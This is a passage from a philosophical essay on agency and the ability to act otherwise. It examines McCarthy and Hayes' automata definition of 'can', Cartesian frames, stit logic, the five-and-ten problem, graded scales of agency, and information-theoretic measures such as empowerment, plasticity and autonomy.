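Steward does not think that random particles are enough either. In her *Précis*, she distinguishes the worry that the past fixes what an agent does from the worry that the agent's parts fix it. Chance among particles removes only the first worry. Each part of a mechanism that works well must do what its circumstances require, and she fears that people would have no agency if they were mechanisms in this sense. She therefore proposes that a whole animal can affect its own parts, somewhat as a driver who presses a pedal moves the clutch plates without knowing that they exist.

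On this view, the chess program with the radiation detector would still not be an agent, because its parts would do everything. But in her *Replies*, Steward says that an animal's agency consists entirely of what goes on in its parts, such as neurons firing. She admits that her account of how a whole could nevertheless direct its parts is far from complete. Until somebody completes it, we have no independent way to check that spiders direct their parts and machines do not.

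List answers the problem of luck by distinguishing open options from random ones. He says an agent controls a choice if she endorses it and chooses on that basis, another choice was possible, and her intention made the difference to what she did. Kokko (2023), in *How to Amend Christian List’s Theory on Free Will*, objects that endorsement does not help if the step from reasons to choice is undetermined. If you correctly see that A is better than B, but your reasons do not determine that you choose A, you may choose B for no good reason. A one-in-a-million chance of this would hardly matter, but any effect it had would make you respond less well to your reasons.

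Kokko warns that List's theory could leave the agent with only one physically possible choice while describing that choice as random at the psychological level. The proposed remedy is to let reasons determine the choice and to place the indeterminism elsewhere in the psychological description. This is close to how we ordinarily think about decisions. Before Joe has weighed his reasons, both answers are open to him in the sense that he can compare them and would act on whichever seemed better. If he might still act against his reasons after weighing them, that would not make him any freer.

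### A program that repeats itself

Suppose each of two chess programs repeats its move whenever an engineer reruns it from the same saved state. One always plays the first legal move on its list. The other searches thousands of continuations, scores them and plays the move with the highest score.

On Steward's view, neither program is an agent. The saved state and the code guarantee each move, so neither program settles what it does, even though the second one searches. The same standard applies to people, but we can't save and rerun a human brain, so no experiment has shown that a person in an identical state would ever act differently.

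In McAllester's sense of "could", by contrast, both programs could have played a different move, because both had other legal moves. The conditional and dispositional analyses distinguish between them. If a bishop move had won a piece, the second program would probably have played it, whereas the first would have played whatever came first on its list. On these analyses, the engineer can learn what a program is able to do only by changing the position or the goal and seeing whether the move changes appropriately. Rerunning the program from an identical state shows only that it is deterministic, which compatibilists already grant.

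This is still not enough for agency. A thermostat also behaves differently when the room is warmer, but it does not compare keeping the heating off with turning it on. To exclude the thermostat, a compatibilist has to require that the system represent several options and select one by evaluating them. The second program meets that requirement, at least in a basic way. Knowing that the program is deterministic does not settle whether its scores amount to reasons or its selection to a choice.

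For List, explaining something as an agent presupposes that it has options, so whether the program can act otherwise depends on how we need to describe it. If the best explanation of its play mentions only the position, its aim of winning and the moves it could consider, then several moves are possible at that level, even though the complete state of the computer allows only one. But we can also print out the second program's scores. If they belong in the description of the program as an agent, that description allows only one move. We can rarely do this with people, because nobody has a list of their scores.

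## Working out formally what a system can do

To work out what a chess program could have done, an engineer has to change something, and the answer depends on what she changes. A similar problem arises for a program that plans ahead by comparing the results of the actions it can take. This requires a sense of "can" in which a deterministic machine has several options. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), McCarthy and Hayes tried to define such a sense precisely enough for a computer to use.

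### Cutting the output lines

McCarthy and Hayes treat the world as a system of connected automata that send one another signals. To find out what one automaton can do, we disconnect its output lines and send our own signals along them. The automaton "can" bring about a condition if some sequence of signals on those lines would eventually make the condition true. The definition ignores the automaton's internal workings, which determine the signals it actually sends.

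McCarthy returned to the definition in 2000 and explained it with three automata, whose states are a₁, a₂ and a₃. Automata 1 and 3 send the signals s₁ and s₃ to automaton 2, which sends s₂ back to automaton 1. At each step the states change by these rules:

- a₁(t+1) = a₁(t) + s₂(t)
- a₂(t+1) = a₂(t) + s₁(t) + 2s₃(t)
- a₃(t+1) = 0 if a₃(t) = 0, and a₃(t) + 1 otherwise

Automaton 1 sends 2 when its state is 0, and 1 otherwise. Automaton 2 always sends 1. Automaton 3 sends 0 when its state is 0, and 1 otherwise.

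Suppose all three automata start in state 0. Automaton 1 sends 2 and automaton 3 sends 0, so automaton 2 moves to state 2. Automaton 2 only adds the signals it receives, so its state can never fall and it will never be in state 1.

Suppose we cut automaton 1's output line and feed in a 1 at the first step. Automaton 2 then moves to state 1. So automaton 1 can put automaton 2 in state 1, but it won't. McCarthy used "I can, but I won't" as the paper's epigraph and credited it to Sarah McCarthy, aged four.

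If we cut automaton 3's line instead, automaton 1 still sends its 2. The new state of automaton 2 is 2 + 2s₃, which is at least 2 whatever we feed in, so automaton 3 cannot put automaton 2 in state 1. (McCarthy's explanation of this result gives the state after one step as 1, but his equations give 2, and his conclusion is correct.)

In the same example, automaton 3 starts in state 0 and must stay there, so it always sends 0. But if we cut its line and feed in a 1, automaton 2 jumps straight to state 4. By the definition, automaton 3 therefore "can" cause that jump, even though its own rules never let it send a 1. McCarthy accepted this consequence and concluded that what an agent can do depends on its environment, not its internal structure.

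A thermostat also passes this test. If we cut the wire to the boiler and send "off" while the room is cold, the heating stays off, so the thermostat "can" leave it off. On the two-way conception of powers, however, a thermostat cannot do this. McCarthy's "can" describes what difference something in the thermostat's position could make, but not whether the thermostat has any choice about making it. McCarthy required more than this "can" for free will. He ascribed none to a car and a little to a chess program, because the chess program considers alternatives.

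### Where to make the cut

To apply the definition to a person, we have to decide where the person's output lines are. McCarthy and Hayes considered several places, and each gives a different answer about what the person can do.

| Where we cut | What the person can do | What the person cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| At the joints | Jump over a building | Fit through a hole that is too small |
| Between the spinal cord and the muscles | Ride a unicycle, even without having learned | Jump over a building |
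| Just after an imagined "organ of will" | Dial any number that somebody reads out | Dial the President's secret number without knowing it |

A cut at the joints lets us choose any movements, including ones that no human muscles are strong enough to make. A cut at the nerves takes the limits of the muscles into account but allows any pattern of nerve signals, so by this standard everybody can ride a unicycle. The organ of will is an imaginary part that makes decisions and passes them to the rest of the brain, which holds the person's knowledge. McCarthy admitted that nobody could define it precisely, but thought it might be a useful approximation.

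Even the last cut does not explain why somebody might say "I cannot go without saying goodbye", meaning that doing so would hurt a child's feelings. We could keep narrowing the sense of "can" until people can do only what they do, but then the word would be useless. McCarthy and Hayes concluded that there is no single best sense, and that people sometimes use two senses in one sentence.

This clarifies what people disagree about in some hard cases. The man who is too afraid to touch a dog can stroke it if we place the cut at his nerves, because the right nerve signals would move his hand. He cannot if we place the cut before the fear has its effect, because the fear would block whatever we fed in. Choosing a cut therefore specifies what "the same situation" holds fixed, since everything beyond the cut stays as it is while everything before it can vary.

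### Knowing what one can do

Opening a safe takes more than the right position. Suppose the combination is 34125. Anyone standing at the safe could turn the dial to those numbers, but someone who doesn't know them cannot simply decide to open it. McCarthy and Hayes call a strategy feasible for a person only if she has the knowledge and abilities it requires. In their notation, a person p can carry out the plan of entering her own idea of the combination, and this opens the safe if

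idea-of-combination(p, safe, s) = combination(safe)

where s is the present situation. They applied the same thought to computers and listed three things that "the program can achieve this goal" might mean:

- The computer has room in memory for some subprogram that would achieve the goal if it ran, whether or not the main program has any information about it.
- Such a subprogram exists, and the information in memory implies that it would work, by a proof that the program is able to check.
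- The program's usual way of solving problems would find the subprogram if the program adopted the goal.

In the weakest sense of "can", an ordinary laptop can already do anything that a program small enough to fit on it would do, even if nobody has written that program. The strongest sense is closest to what we mean when we say that a cook can make an omelette. We mean that if she wanted one she would find a way to make it, not merely that her hands could make the right movements.

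McCarthy also separated having choices from knowing that one has them. A typical chess program tries its legal moves one at a time and compares their scores, but never considers the set of moves as a whole. Human players do this when they call a position cramped, meaning that it offers few moves that are not disastrous, and when they try to cramp their opponents. McCarthy thought robots would need this ability too, so that a robot with too few options could arrange to have more next time.

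*Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2002) defines one situation as at least as free as another if every outcome achievable with a single action in the second is also achievable with a single action in the first. Empowerment is a related measure, expressed in bits. McCarthy notes that people sometimes want fewer options, as when they burn their bridges or promise to love someone until death.

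Knowing one's options matters for sophisticated planning, but requiring it for agency would be too strict. A dog that holds back from a sausage may have no idea of the set of things it could do.

### Tables of options

McCarthy starts with a machine and works out its options, but we can also start with the options and work out what they allow. In *Cartesian Frames*, a talk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Garrabrant (2020) represents a choice as a table. The rows are the agent's options, the columns are the ways the environment might be, and each cell contains the resulting outcome. Formally, a Cartesian frame over a set W of outcomes consists of a set A of options, a set E of environments and a rule that assigns an outcome a·e in W to each a in A and e in E.

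Let S be any set of outcomes, such as all those in which a certain arm is up. The definitions are:

- S is **ensurable** if there is an option a such that a·e is in S for every environment e. At least one row lies entirely inside S.
- S is **preventable** if there is an option a such that a·e is outside S for every environment e. At least one row lies entirely outside S.
- S is **controllable** if it is both ensurable and preventable.

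Suppose a woman can choose to raise her arm or to leave it where it is. In the simplest case, nothing interferes.

| | Arm free |
|---|---|
| Chooses to raise it | Up |
| Chooses to leave it | Down |

The top row makes "arm up" ensurable and the bottom row makes it preventable, so it is controllable. Now suppose somebody may be holding the arm down.

| | Arm free | Arm held down |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses to raise it | Up | Down |
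| Chooses to leave it | Down | Down |

She can still prevent "arm up" by leaving the arm alone, but neither row guarantees "arm up", so it is not controllable. Finally, suppose a machine will lift the arm whatever she chooses.

| | Machine lifts the arm |
|---|---|
| Chooses to raise it | Up |
| Chooses to leave it | Up |

"Arm up" now happens in both rows, so it is trivially ensurable but not preventable. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) treat two rows with the same outcomes as a single option, so at this level of description the woman has no choice.

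She has a choice again if we describe the outcomes in more detail. Suppose her muscles tense only when she chooses to raise the arm. If the table distinguishes an arm that rises with tensed muscles from one that rises limp, the two rows differ, and she controls which outcome occurs. Steward's reply to Frankfurt relies on the same kind of difference, since Jones could not change how he voted but could affect whether the vote was his own doing.

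Controllability is a stricter requirement than the ability to act otherwise. If nobody happens to be holding the woman's arm and she raises it, she has acted and could have refrained, even though she had no guarantee of success. In Garrabrant's example, an agent chooses whether to carry an umbrella in rain or sunshine, and controls whether it has one. Garrabrant then adds a third possible environment, in which a meteor hits the earth before the agent is born, and the agent no longer controls anything.

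This happens because the meteor column has the same outcome in every row. A set of outcomes can be ensurable only if it includes that outcome, and preventable only if it does not, so no set can be both. The column in which somebody holds the woman's arm down has the same effect. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, which gives Garrabrant's longer explanation, avoids this result by letting us delete the meteor column, on the assumption that there is no meteor. This is sensible, but it makes control depend on which possibilities we decide to take seriously.

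The tables also show how information can extend control. If the agent can look at the weather before choosing, it gains two options: taking the umbrella only if it rains, and taking it only if the sun shines. It can then control whether having the umbrella matches having rain, which it couldn't do before. McCarthy drew a similar distinction for automata that receive outside signals. In one sense of "can", a fixed sequence of outputs must work whatever signals arrive, while in another the outputs may depend on the signals.

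### Seeing to it that something happens

These tables do not show when a matter became settled, which is central to Steward's account of agency. The logic of "seeing to it that", or stit, represents this explicitly. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (2007) describes the usual structure, in which time is a tree of moments that can branch towards the future but not the past. A history is one complete path through the tree. At each moment, an agent's possible choices divide the histories passing through that moment into groups. The agent chooses a group but not a particular history within it, because the rest may depend on other agents and chance.

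In *The deliberative stit*, John Horty and Nuel Belnap (1995) gave an exact condition for saying that an agent sees to something. According to a review listed under *The deliberative stit* (1996), an agent sees to it that A at a moment on a given history if two things are true:

1. A is true on every history through that moment that is compatible with the agent's choice.
2. A is false on at least one other history through that moment.

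The second, negative condition requires that A was not already settled. Without it, every agent would always count as seeing to it that two and two make four. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) uses the same restriction to define obligations that an agent can violate.

If the woman chooses to raise her arm, it goes up. If she leaves it alone, it either stays down or a friend lifts it. When she raises it, she sees to it that the arm is up, because her choice guarantees this and the arm might have stayed down. But "arm up" is not controllable, because leaving the arm alone would not guarantee that it stayed down. The negative condition requires only that things might have gone otherwise, not that the agent could have ensured this. If a machine would lift the arm in every history, the negative condition fails and she does not see to it that the arm is up.

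We can also define refraining with this operator. An agent refrains from seeing to it that A if she sees to it that she does not see to it that A. The negative condition applies too, so she sees to it that A on at least one other history through the same moment. An agent therefore cannot refrain from something she was unable to do. On this definition, the man in Locke's locked room does not refrain from leaving, although he may refrain from trying the door.

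The negative condition is close to Steward's claim that nobody can settle what something earlier has already settled, and it has the same consequence. If only one history passes through each moment, as determinism implies when histories are complete physical futures, the condition can never be met and nobody ever sees to anything. A compatibilist can use the same logic but read histories differently, for example as the continuations that List says a person's psychological state leaves open. The logic works equally well on either reading, so we cannot use it to decide which futures to count.

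### Options inside the calculation

McCarthy's *Simple Deterministic Free Will* describes choice from the chooser's point of view, dividing it into a part that works out the available actions and their consequences and a part that selects the most preferred action. Suppose one action will leave John with two million dollars, another will leave him with one million, and he prefers more money. The theory of the actions' consequences does not specify which he will choose. If we add the rule that he does whatever leads to the situation he prefers, we can conclude that he will take the two million. The whole process is deterministic, although it uses a nondeterministic theory to work out the consequences.

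In *Good and Real* (2006), Gary Drescher distinguishes choice machines from situation-action machines. A choice machine represents what would happen if it took various actions, and picks one on that basis. A situation-action machine, such as a thermostat, goes straight from the situation to a response. Drescher argues that choosing still has a point for a choice machine whose future is fixed, because its choosing helps determine that future.

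A program that compares options may behave exactly like one that doesn't. McCarthy pointed out that noughts and crosses has few enough positions for a programmer to store the right move for each one in a table. A program using this table could play exactly like one that looks ahead, and it would change its move appropriately if we changed the position. Ken Thompson built such tables for chess endgames with five or fewer pieces. To find out whether a program compares options, an engineer has to examine how it works inside.

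Nobody can read an ape's program, so McCarthy proposed an experiment. An ape pushes a lever that sends a prize left or right, and six baffles then deflect the prize either to the ape or to a rival. Each baffle has two settings, which makes 64 combinations. If an ape trained on 32 of them could handle the other 32 without further trial and error, McCarthy would conclude that it predicted the path of the prize. Six baffles make a better test than one, because with one the ape could just learn which way to push. But an ape might still discover a short rule that works for all 64 combinations, so the experiment would have to rule out such shortcuts.

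McCarthy thought that animals almost never compare consequences, and that a frog catching a fly simply reacts to it. If he is right, the spiders that Steward counts as agents are not choice machines, unless *Portia* spiders compare routes when they take detours. Comparing consequences is good evidence of an ability to refrain, but Steward's definition of agency does not require it.

### "Could" as a product of deliberation

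In *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky explains "could" as a label that a planning process gives to the states it can reach. Starting from the present, the process labels as reachable whatever its actions lead to, without first checking which action it will choose. So a person on a cliff can truthfully say that she could jump, although nothing would make her do it. In *Decision theory: Why we need to reduce "could", "would", "should"* (2009), Anna Salamon describes agents that list actions they "could" take, estimate what "would" happen after each, and pick the one they "should" take. She asks where these alternatives come from, given that the agent will do only one thing.

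Part of the answer is that deciding takes time. McCarthy and Hayes noted that a reasoning program has not computed what it will do until it finishes deciding, so it can appropriately treat every available output as something it can do. The computer scientists Manuel and Lenore Blum make a similar point in their work on consciousness, describing free will as the freedom to compute the consequences of different actions, as far as time, memory and information allow, and to choose the one that best suits one's goals. A chess program with a minute to move, for example, has to do the calculation because there is no result to look up until it finishes.

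McCarthy imagined superhuman Martians who could work out a chess computer's move in advance by following its electronics. A human opponent might only be able to rule out some obvious blunders, leaving two likely moves. If "could" meant only "might, for all we know", the computer would no longer have both options once an observer could predict its move. On Yudkowsky's account it still has both, because its search must consider each of them to reach a decision.

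But a search can contain mistakes. The man in the locked room considers leaving, labels it as something he could do, and decides to stay. A badly programmed robot might similarly consider walking through a wall. The labels therefore explain how an agent thinks about its options, but we still need something like McCarthy's cut to find out whether the actions would succeed.

### The five-and-ten problem

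*Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) discusses a stranger difficulty, which faces an agent that can prove things about itself. The agent knows its own program and may take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. The program searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x dollars, and if I take the ten I get y dollars". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

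The agent ought to take the ten. The trouble is that in ordinary logic "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false. If the agent takes the five, it is therefore true in this sense that if it takes the ten, it gets nothing. Let P be the statement "If I take the five I get five dollars, and if I take the ten I get nothing." The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose P is provable. Then my search will find the proof, given enough time, and I will take the five.
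2. In that case I will get five dollars, and I will not take the ten, so both halves of P will be true.
3. So if P is provable, P is true.

According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. The agent can therefore prove P, so it takes the five. P is true, so the agent has made no logical mistake. But P is true only because the agent took the five, and it took the five because it proved P.

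The agent needed to know what would happen if it took the ten, and the "if" of ordinary logic doesn't provide that. One remedy is to require the agent to take an option immediately if it ever proves that it won't. As long as everything it can prove is true, it will never find such a proof, because taking the option would make the conclusion false. This rule stops the agent from proving in advance which bill it will leave, but doesn't explain what makes a claim about taking that bill correct.

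McCarthy's cut offers an explanation. Once we disconnect the agent's output line, nothing in the remaining system determines which bill the agent takes, so we can feed in "take the ten" without contradiction and get ten dollars as the result. But we again have to decide where to cut. Suppose somebody ran an exact copy of the agent's program to predict its choice, and put money in an envelope depending on the result. Cutting only the agent's own output line leaves the copy and the envelope as they were, but changing the program's output wherever it runs may also change what is in the envelope. Salamon compared cuts at an agent's action, at its physical make-up and at the output of its algorithm, and found that they describe different kinds of decision-maker.

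### What the methods assume

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* explicitly takes an agent's free choice among options as basic. McCarthy's definition lets us send any signal down the cut lines, and stit logic begins with a function that assigns choices to agents. None of these methods tests whether the choices belong to the supposed agent. A physicist could treat a radium atom as an agent with the options "decay now" and "don't decay now". The deliberative operator would then imply that the atom sees to it that it decays, which nobody believes.

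A Cartesian frame does not determine which side of its table is the agent, because swapping the rows and columns gives another frame. In the umbrella example, the weather then controls whether it rains, in the same sense in which the person controlled whether to carry an umbrella. Garrabrant treats this symmetry as a feature of the mathematics, and it causes no problem if we already know that weather is not an agent. But we cannot find out whether a robot is an agent by drawing up a table for it.

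The methods also assume that we can change an action and leave everything else as it was. To show a problem with this, McCarthy and Hayes imagined asking a man how he would feel if he challenged somebody to a duel tomorrow and that person accepted. He might reply that he can't imagine the state of mind in which he would do it. His feelings would depend on whether the words simply popped out of his mouth or a drug had made him belligerent. "Suppose you challenged him" does not describe a definite situation until we say how the challenge came about.

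McCarthy's note *Concepts Defined Relative to a Theory* concludes from such cases that ideas about what would have happened can be defined only relative to a theory, not in terms of the world itself, but can still be very useful. This seems right, so anyone who claims that a system can do something should state the theory behind the claim. An engineer who draws up a table for a thermostat in a cold room must first decide whether to include a row for "leave the heating off". The heating may turn out to be controllable if she includes the row, but it will not if she leaves it out. The arithmetic is correct either way, so she has to study the thermostat to decide whether the row belongs in the table.

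## Grading agency by levels, dimensions and measurements

A simple yes or no can hide a large difference. Steward counts both dogs and spiders as agents, but she thinks that a spider has less freedom than a dog. Before we put systems like these on a scale, we need to decide what the scale measures. At least four things could come in degrees:

- how many options a system has
- how far its behaviour depends on itself and not on outside causes
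- how wide a range of goals it can pursue
- how much it knows about its own options

The dimensions of agency do not always increase together. At the start of a game, a chess program playing White has 20 legal moves and can list them all, but it has only one goal, which somebody else gave it. A bacterium can do little more than keep swimming or change direction, and it knows nothing about its options, yet its swimming keeps it alive.

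Some definitions leave no room for degrees of agency. A two-way power is one that need not take effect once conditions are right, and it is hard to see how a power could be slightly two-way. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that the account by Barandiaran and colleagues is also all or nothing, because a system that fails any one of its conditions is not an agent. If agency has no degrees, only its exercise varies, so a woman under house arrest has fewer options than before but is no less an agent.

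This view explains why extra options alone do not produce an agent. A thermostat with a hundred temperature settings still cannot leave the heating off when the room is colder than the setting. The view is less convincing about borderline cases. If agency evolved, some early animals could probably hold back in a few situations and not in others. Steward could reply that such an animal had some two-way powers and lacked others. Each power would then be all or nothing, but animals could have more or fewer of them. That leaves room for a scale, provided we use it only to compare agents and not to decide what counts as one, though most published scales are used for both.

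### Giddens's conditions as a ladder

In *Technik und Handeln* (2002), Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer turned three of Giddens's claims about agents into a scale of agency. At the lowest level, causality, acting means making a difference to an existing state or course of events. At the middle level, contingency, the actor could have acted differently. At the highest level, intentionality, actors can usually explain what they did if asked.

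Giddens meant these as aspects of a single concept, and Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer admit that they depart from his intention. They think he created difficulties for himself over whether every action must have an intentional aspect, and they argue that these difficulties disappear if not every aspect matters in every situation.

Their example is a bank. As long as a customer only wants money, it makes no difference whether a clerk or a cash machine counts it out. The difference appears when the customer has a change of mind and asks for a smaller sum in small notes. The clerk can do this, while the machine carries on with its program. Each level also has degrees of its own:

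| Level | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | A brief disturbance | A lasting change in how people act |
| Contingency | Selecting from a few given alternatives | Generating one's own alternatives |
| Intentionality | Observers ascribe simple dispositions to the thing | Complex concepts such as belief and intention guide its behaviour |

The middle level, which is meant to correspond to the ability to act otherwise, is too broad. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer describe two sides of it, responding to new circumstances and changing one's behaviour so that others cannot easily predict it. A thermostat responds to new circumstances and a radium atom is unpredictable, but neither can refrain from anything. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer also put the if-else rules of ordinary software at the low end of this level, so even a thermostat would count as able to act otherwise.

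The highest level has a different problem, which is that one of its two criteria is much less demanding than the other. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer place something at this level if the vocabulary of beliefs and intentions either helps to control its behaviour or helps others to interpret it. The first criterion is substantial, but some software agents meet it because they organise what they do using components that their programmers labelled beliefs, desires and intentions. Even a car could meet the second, since people say that it doesn't want to start.

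The levels are cumulative, so anything on the third must also meet the condition for the second. But the standard conception of agency does not require that an agent could have done otherwise. A person who acts for a reason when she has no alternative would have intentionality without contingency, a combination that none of the levels covers.

Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's advice on using the scale is more useful than the order of its levels. They recommend choosing the level to suit the situation, and holding machines to no higher standard than we apply to people in that situation. For example, if all that matters about a bank clerk is that we get our money, we should require no more of a cash machine.

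### A brake that moves up the scale

Rammert's paper on the Airbus also contains a scale for technical objects alone. It has five steps:

| Step | What the object does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Moves only when something outside moves it | Hammer, punched card |
| Semi-active | Does one thing by itself | Machine tool, record player |
| Reactive | Adjusts through feedback | Adaptive heating system |
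| Proactive | Starts its own programs | Car stabilisation, help program |
| Cooperative | Coordinates several parts that act by themselves | Mobile robots, smart home |

A brake can be at any of these levels. A purely mechanical brake is passive. If engineers add a small motor, it becomes semi-active, and if they add an instrument that measures the effect and feeds the result back, it becomes reactive. The brakes of a French or German high-speed train are proactive, because they monitor conditions inside and outside the train, calculate, and start braking by themselves. If the brakes on different wheels also communicate, the system is cooperative.

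Rammert remarks that calling an engine an agent adds nothing. This applies to the first two steps, and perhaps to the third. He thinks it becomes useful to talk of agency when parts can behave in more than one way, search for information and change the frame within which they act.

The scale is a good guide to how much a machine does without an operator, which is close to initiation, but a poor guide to whether the machine can refrain from acting. A train brake that calculates that it must brake has no more power to hold back than a thermostat has. Communication doesn't change this, since two thermostats that exchange readings only have more inputs.

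Rammert also warns against assuming that people always belong at the top of the scale. A clerk who hands over five banknotes may be acting from pure routine, and Rammert estimates that only five per cent of human activities involve reflected intentions. But he adds that people can switch to reflection when something goes wrong. Such a scale therefore grades what a person is doing at the moment, and someone with a low grade may be capable of much more.

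### Profiles instead of ranks

We can score each system on several features instead of ranking all systems in a single order. For people and machines that work together, these features could include how active each one is, how well it adapts, how it interacts with others and whether it treats them as persons.

We could also grade each participant's agency by its impact on the joint result. A participant can set the goals, gather or evaluate information, or carry out the action, while designers and regulators affect the result indirectly. By this measure, a doctor who accepts every diagnosis a program suggests would have less agency than the program, even though she makes the final decision.

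This is a sensible way to find out who influences a hospital's decisions, but influence is not agency in the sense considered here. Suppose an engineer moves from a company that ignores her warnings to one that acts on them. If agency were influence, the move would make her more of an agent, even though she could speak up or keep quiet at both companies and only other people's responses changed.

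Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes a five-part profile of agency, intended mainly for AI systems: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the surrounding world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. Dung argues that such profiles are more informative than alternative accounts and suggests that they may help explain when AI systems would seek power.

With a profile, we may be unable to say which of two systems is more of an agent. If one system scores at least as high on every part and higher on some, it clearly ranks first, but this happens less often as the number of parts grows. If scores on five parts were unrelated and never tied, one of two randomly chosen systems would score higher on all five in only 1 of 16 comparisons on average.

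In the remaining cases we have to weigh the parts against one another. Suppose system A scores 8 for planning and 2 for autonomy, while system B scores 1 and 6. With equal weights, A leads by 10 to 7. If autonomy counts double, B leads by 13 to 12. Nothing about the systems determines the weights, and adding the scores makes sense only if a point of planning is comparable with a point of autonomy. Someone deciding which program to supervise more closely may have good reasons for one set of weights, while someone asking about moral status may have equally good reasons for another.

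### Counting options in bits

Information theory offers units that do not depend on anyone's judgement about scores. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment, which measures how much a system's actions can affect what it later senses. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as a channel capacity, the greatest amount of information that can reliably pass through a channel. Here the channel runs from the system's actions A, through the world, to its later sensor readings S:

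empowerment = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty, in bits, about what the sensors will register. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the action. The difference is the information the action carries about the reading. The maximum is over all possible ways of choosing actions.

In a world without chance, knowing the action removes all uncertainty about the resulting sensor reading, so empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the system can bring about. For example, a walker on a grid might be able to step north, south, east or west, or stay put, and sense only which square it is on. If it steps into a wall, it stays where it was.

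| Situation | Possible results | Empowerment for one step |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits |
| Corner | 3 | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits |
| Walls on all four sides | 1 | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |

Chance can reduce empowerment to zero even when several results are possible. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two squares the walker lands on, whatever action the walker takes. The uncertainty about its position is one bit whether or not we know the action, so the action carries no information about the position. Partial control gives a value in between. If a system has two actions, and each produces its own result nine times out of ten and the other result otherwise, its empowerment is 0.53 bits instead of 1.

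Over several steps, empowerment depends on the number of different squares the walker can end on, not the number of routes. Two steps on open floor allow 25 sequences of actions but only 13 final squares, which gives 3.70 bits. Klyubin and his co-authors calculated five-step empowerment for every square of a 10-by-10 maze. The values ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable squares) to 5.52 bits (46 squares). On an unbounded open floor, the walker could reach 61 squares in five steps.

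The number of steps has to suit the problem. If the walker had enough steps to reach all 100 squares from anywhere, its empowerment would be 6.64 bits everywhere, and we could no longer tell a dead end from a junction.

Empowerment also depends on what a system can sense. In another of these experiments, a walker could push a box. Being near the box increased the walker's empowerment only when it could sense the box, because it could then distinguish results that had been possible all along. Empowerment measures perceptible control, so a system can gain it without gaining any options.

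Salge and colleagues stress that empowerment concerns what a system could do, not what it does. Like McCarthy's "can", the calculation allows any action, whatever the system's actual strategy. A robot whose program never moves its legs therefore has the same empowerment as one that walks, if their legs and sensors are the same. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) similarly says that the calculation scores a person's state and does not model what the person will do.

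### Influence in the other direction

A system that affects the world but doesn't respond to it would be a strange kind of agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) therefore also measures plasticity, which is how much a system's observations influence its actions. Once set, a kitchen timer has no plasticity, because only the passing of time determines when it rings. A thermostat has some if the temperature varies unpredictably, because its readings then help us predict what it will do.

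They treat an agent and its environment mathematically as the same type of thing, because each turns a history of signals into a next signal. They prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. If Alice and Bob play poker, for example, Alice's actions are Bob's observations, so her influence on him (her empowerment) is the same quantity as his responsiveness to her (his plasticity). With more chips, she can make more kinds of bet, which raises both her empowerment and Bob's possible plasticity.

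Abel and colleagues also prove that a system can't maximise both over the same period. The sum of the two has an upper limit that depends on the length of the period and the number of possible signals. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. The lever's influence on the light grows steadily from none in the leftmost room, where a fair coin controls the light, to complete control in the rightmost. The mouse has the most to learn from the light at the left end and the most control over it at the right end.

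They speculate that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if its plasticity and its empowerment are both above zero. The test correctly excludes the timer. It also excludes the radium atom, because no input affects when the atom decays. But the thermostat passes, because it reads the temperature and can change it, even though it cannot refrain from acting.

Deterministic systems raise a further difficulty. Abel and colleagues point out that an agent has no plasticity in an environment that responds to each history in only one way, because nothing there could have gone differently. The mathematics treats agent and environment alike, so a program that responds to each history in only one way has no empowerment, as long as we hold that program fixed. Its observations determine its action, so the action carries no further information.

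A deterministic chess program gets a positive value only if we maximise over other programs that could have been in its place. Whether it passes the test therefore depends on whether we hold the program fixed. The equations do not settle that choice, which is part of the old dispute about what "the same situation" includes.

### Independence from the surroundings

Empowerment does not measure how far a system determines its own behaviour. Collier, in *What is Autonomy?*, regards this sort of independence as a matter of degree, which depends on how a system's own organisation compares with that of its interactions with its surroundings. Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues proposed a way to calculate it in a 2006 working paper, and a journal published a version as *Autonomy* (2008). If S is the system's state and E is the history of its environment, their measure is

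autonomy = I(S_next; S_now | E) = H(S_next | E) − H(S_next | S_now, E)

The first term on the right is how uncertain the system's next state is when we know only its surroundings. The second is how uncertain it remains once we also know the system's present state. A system scores high if its own state, rather than its surroundings, determines what it does next.

This measure correctly gives a score of zero to two simple systems that lack autonomy. A puppeteer's movements determine the puppet's, so the first term is zero and so is the score. If a coin toss decides whether a lamp is on or off each second, the surroundings leave one bit of uncertainty about its next state. Knowing its present state does not reduce that uncertainty, so the score is one minus one, or zero.

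Now suppose the lamp alternates between on and off each second, and we do not know in which state it started. Knowing the surroundings still leaves one bit of uncertainty about its next state, but knowing its present state removes that uncertainty. The lamp therefore scores a full bit, although it cannot stop blinking, because it carries its state forward from one second to the next. *Autonomy* (Bertschinger, 2009) also reports a close relationship between the measure and memory. Memory may be necessary for many kinds of agency, but it is not an ability to refrain from acting.

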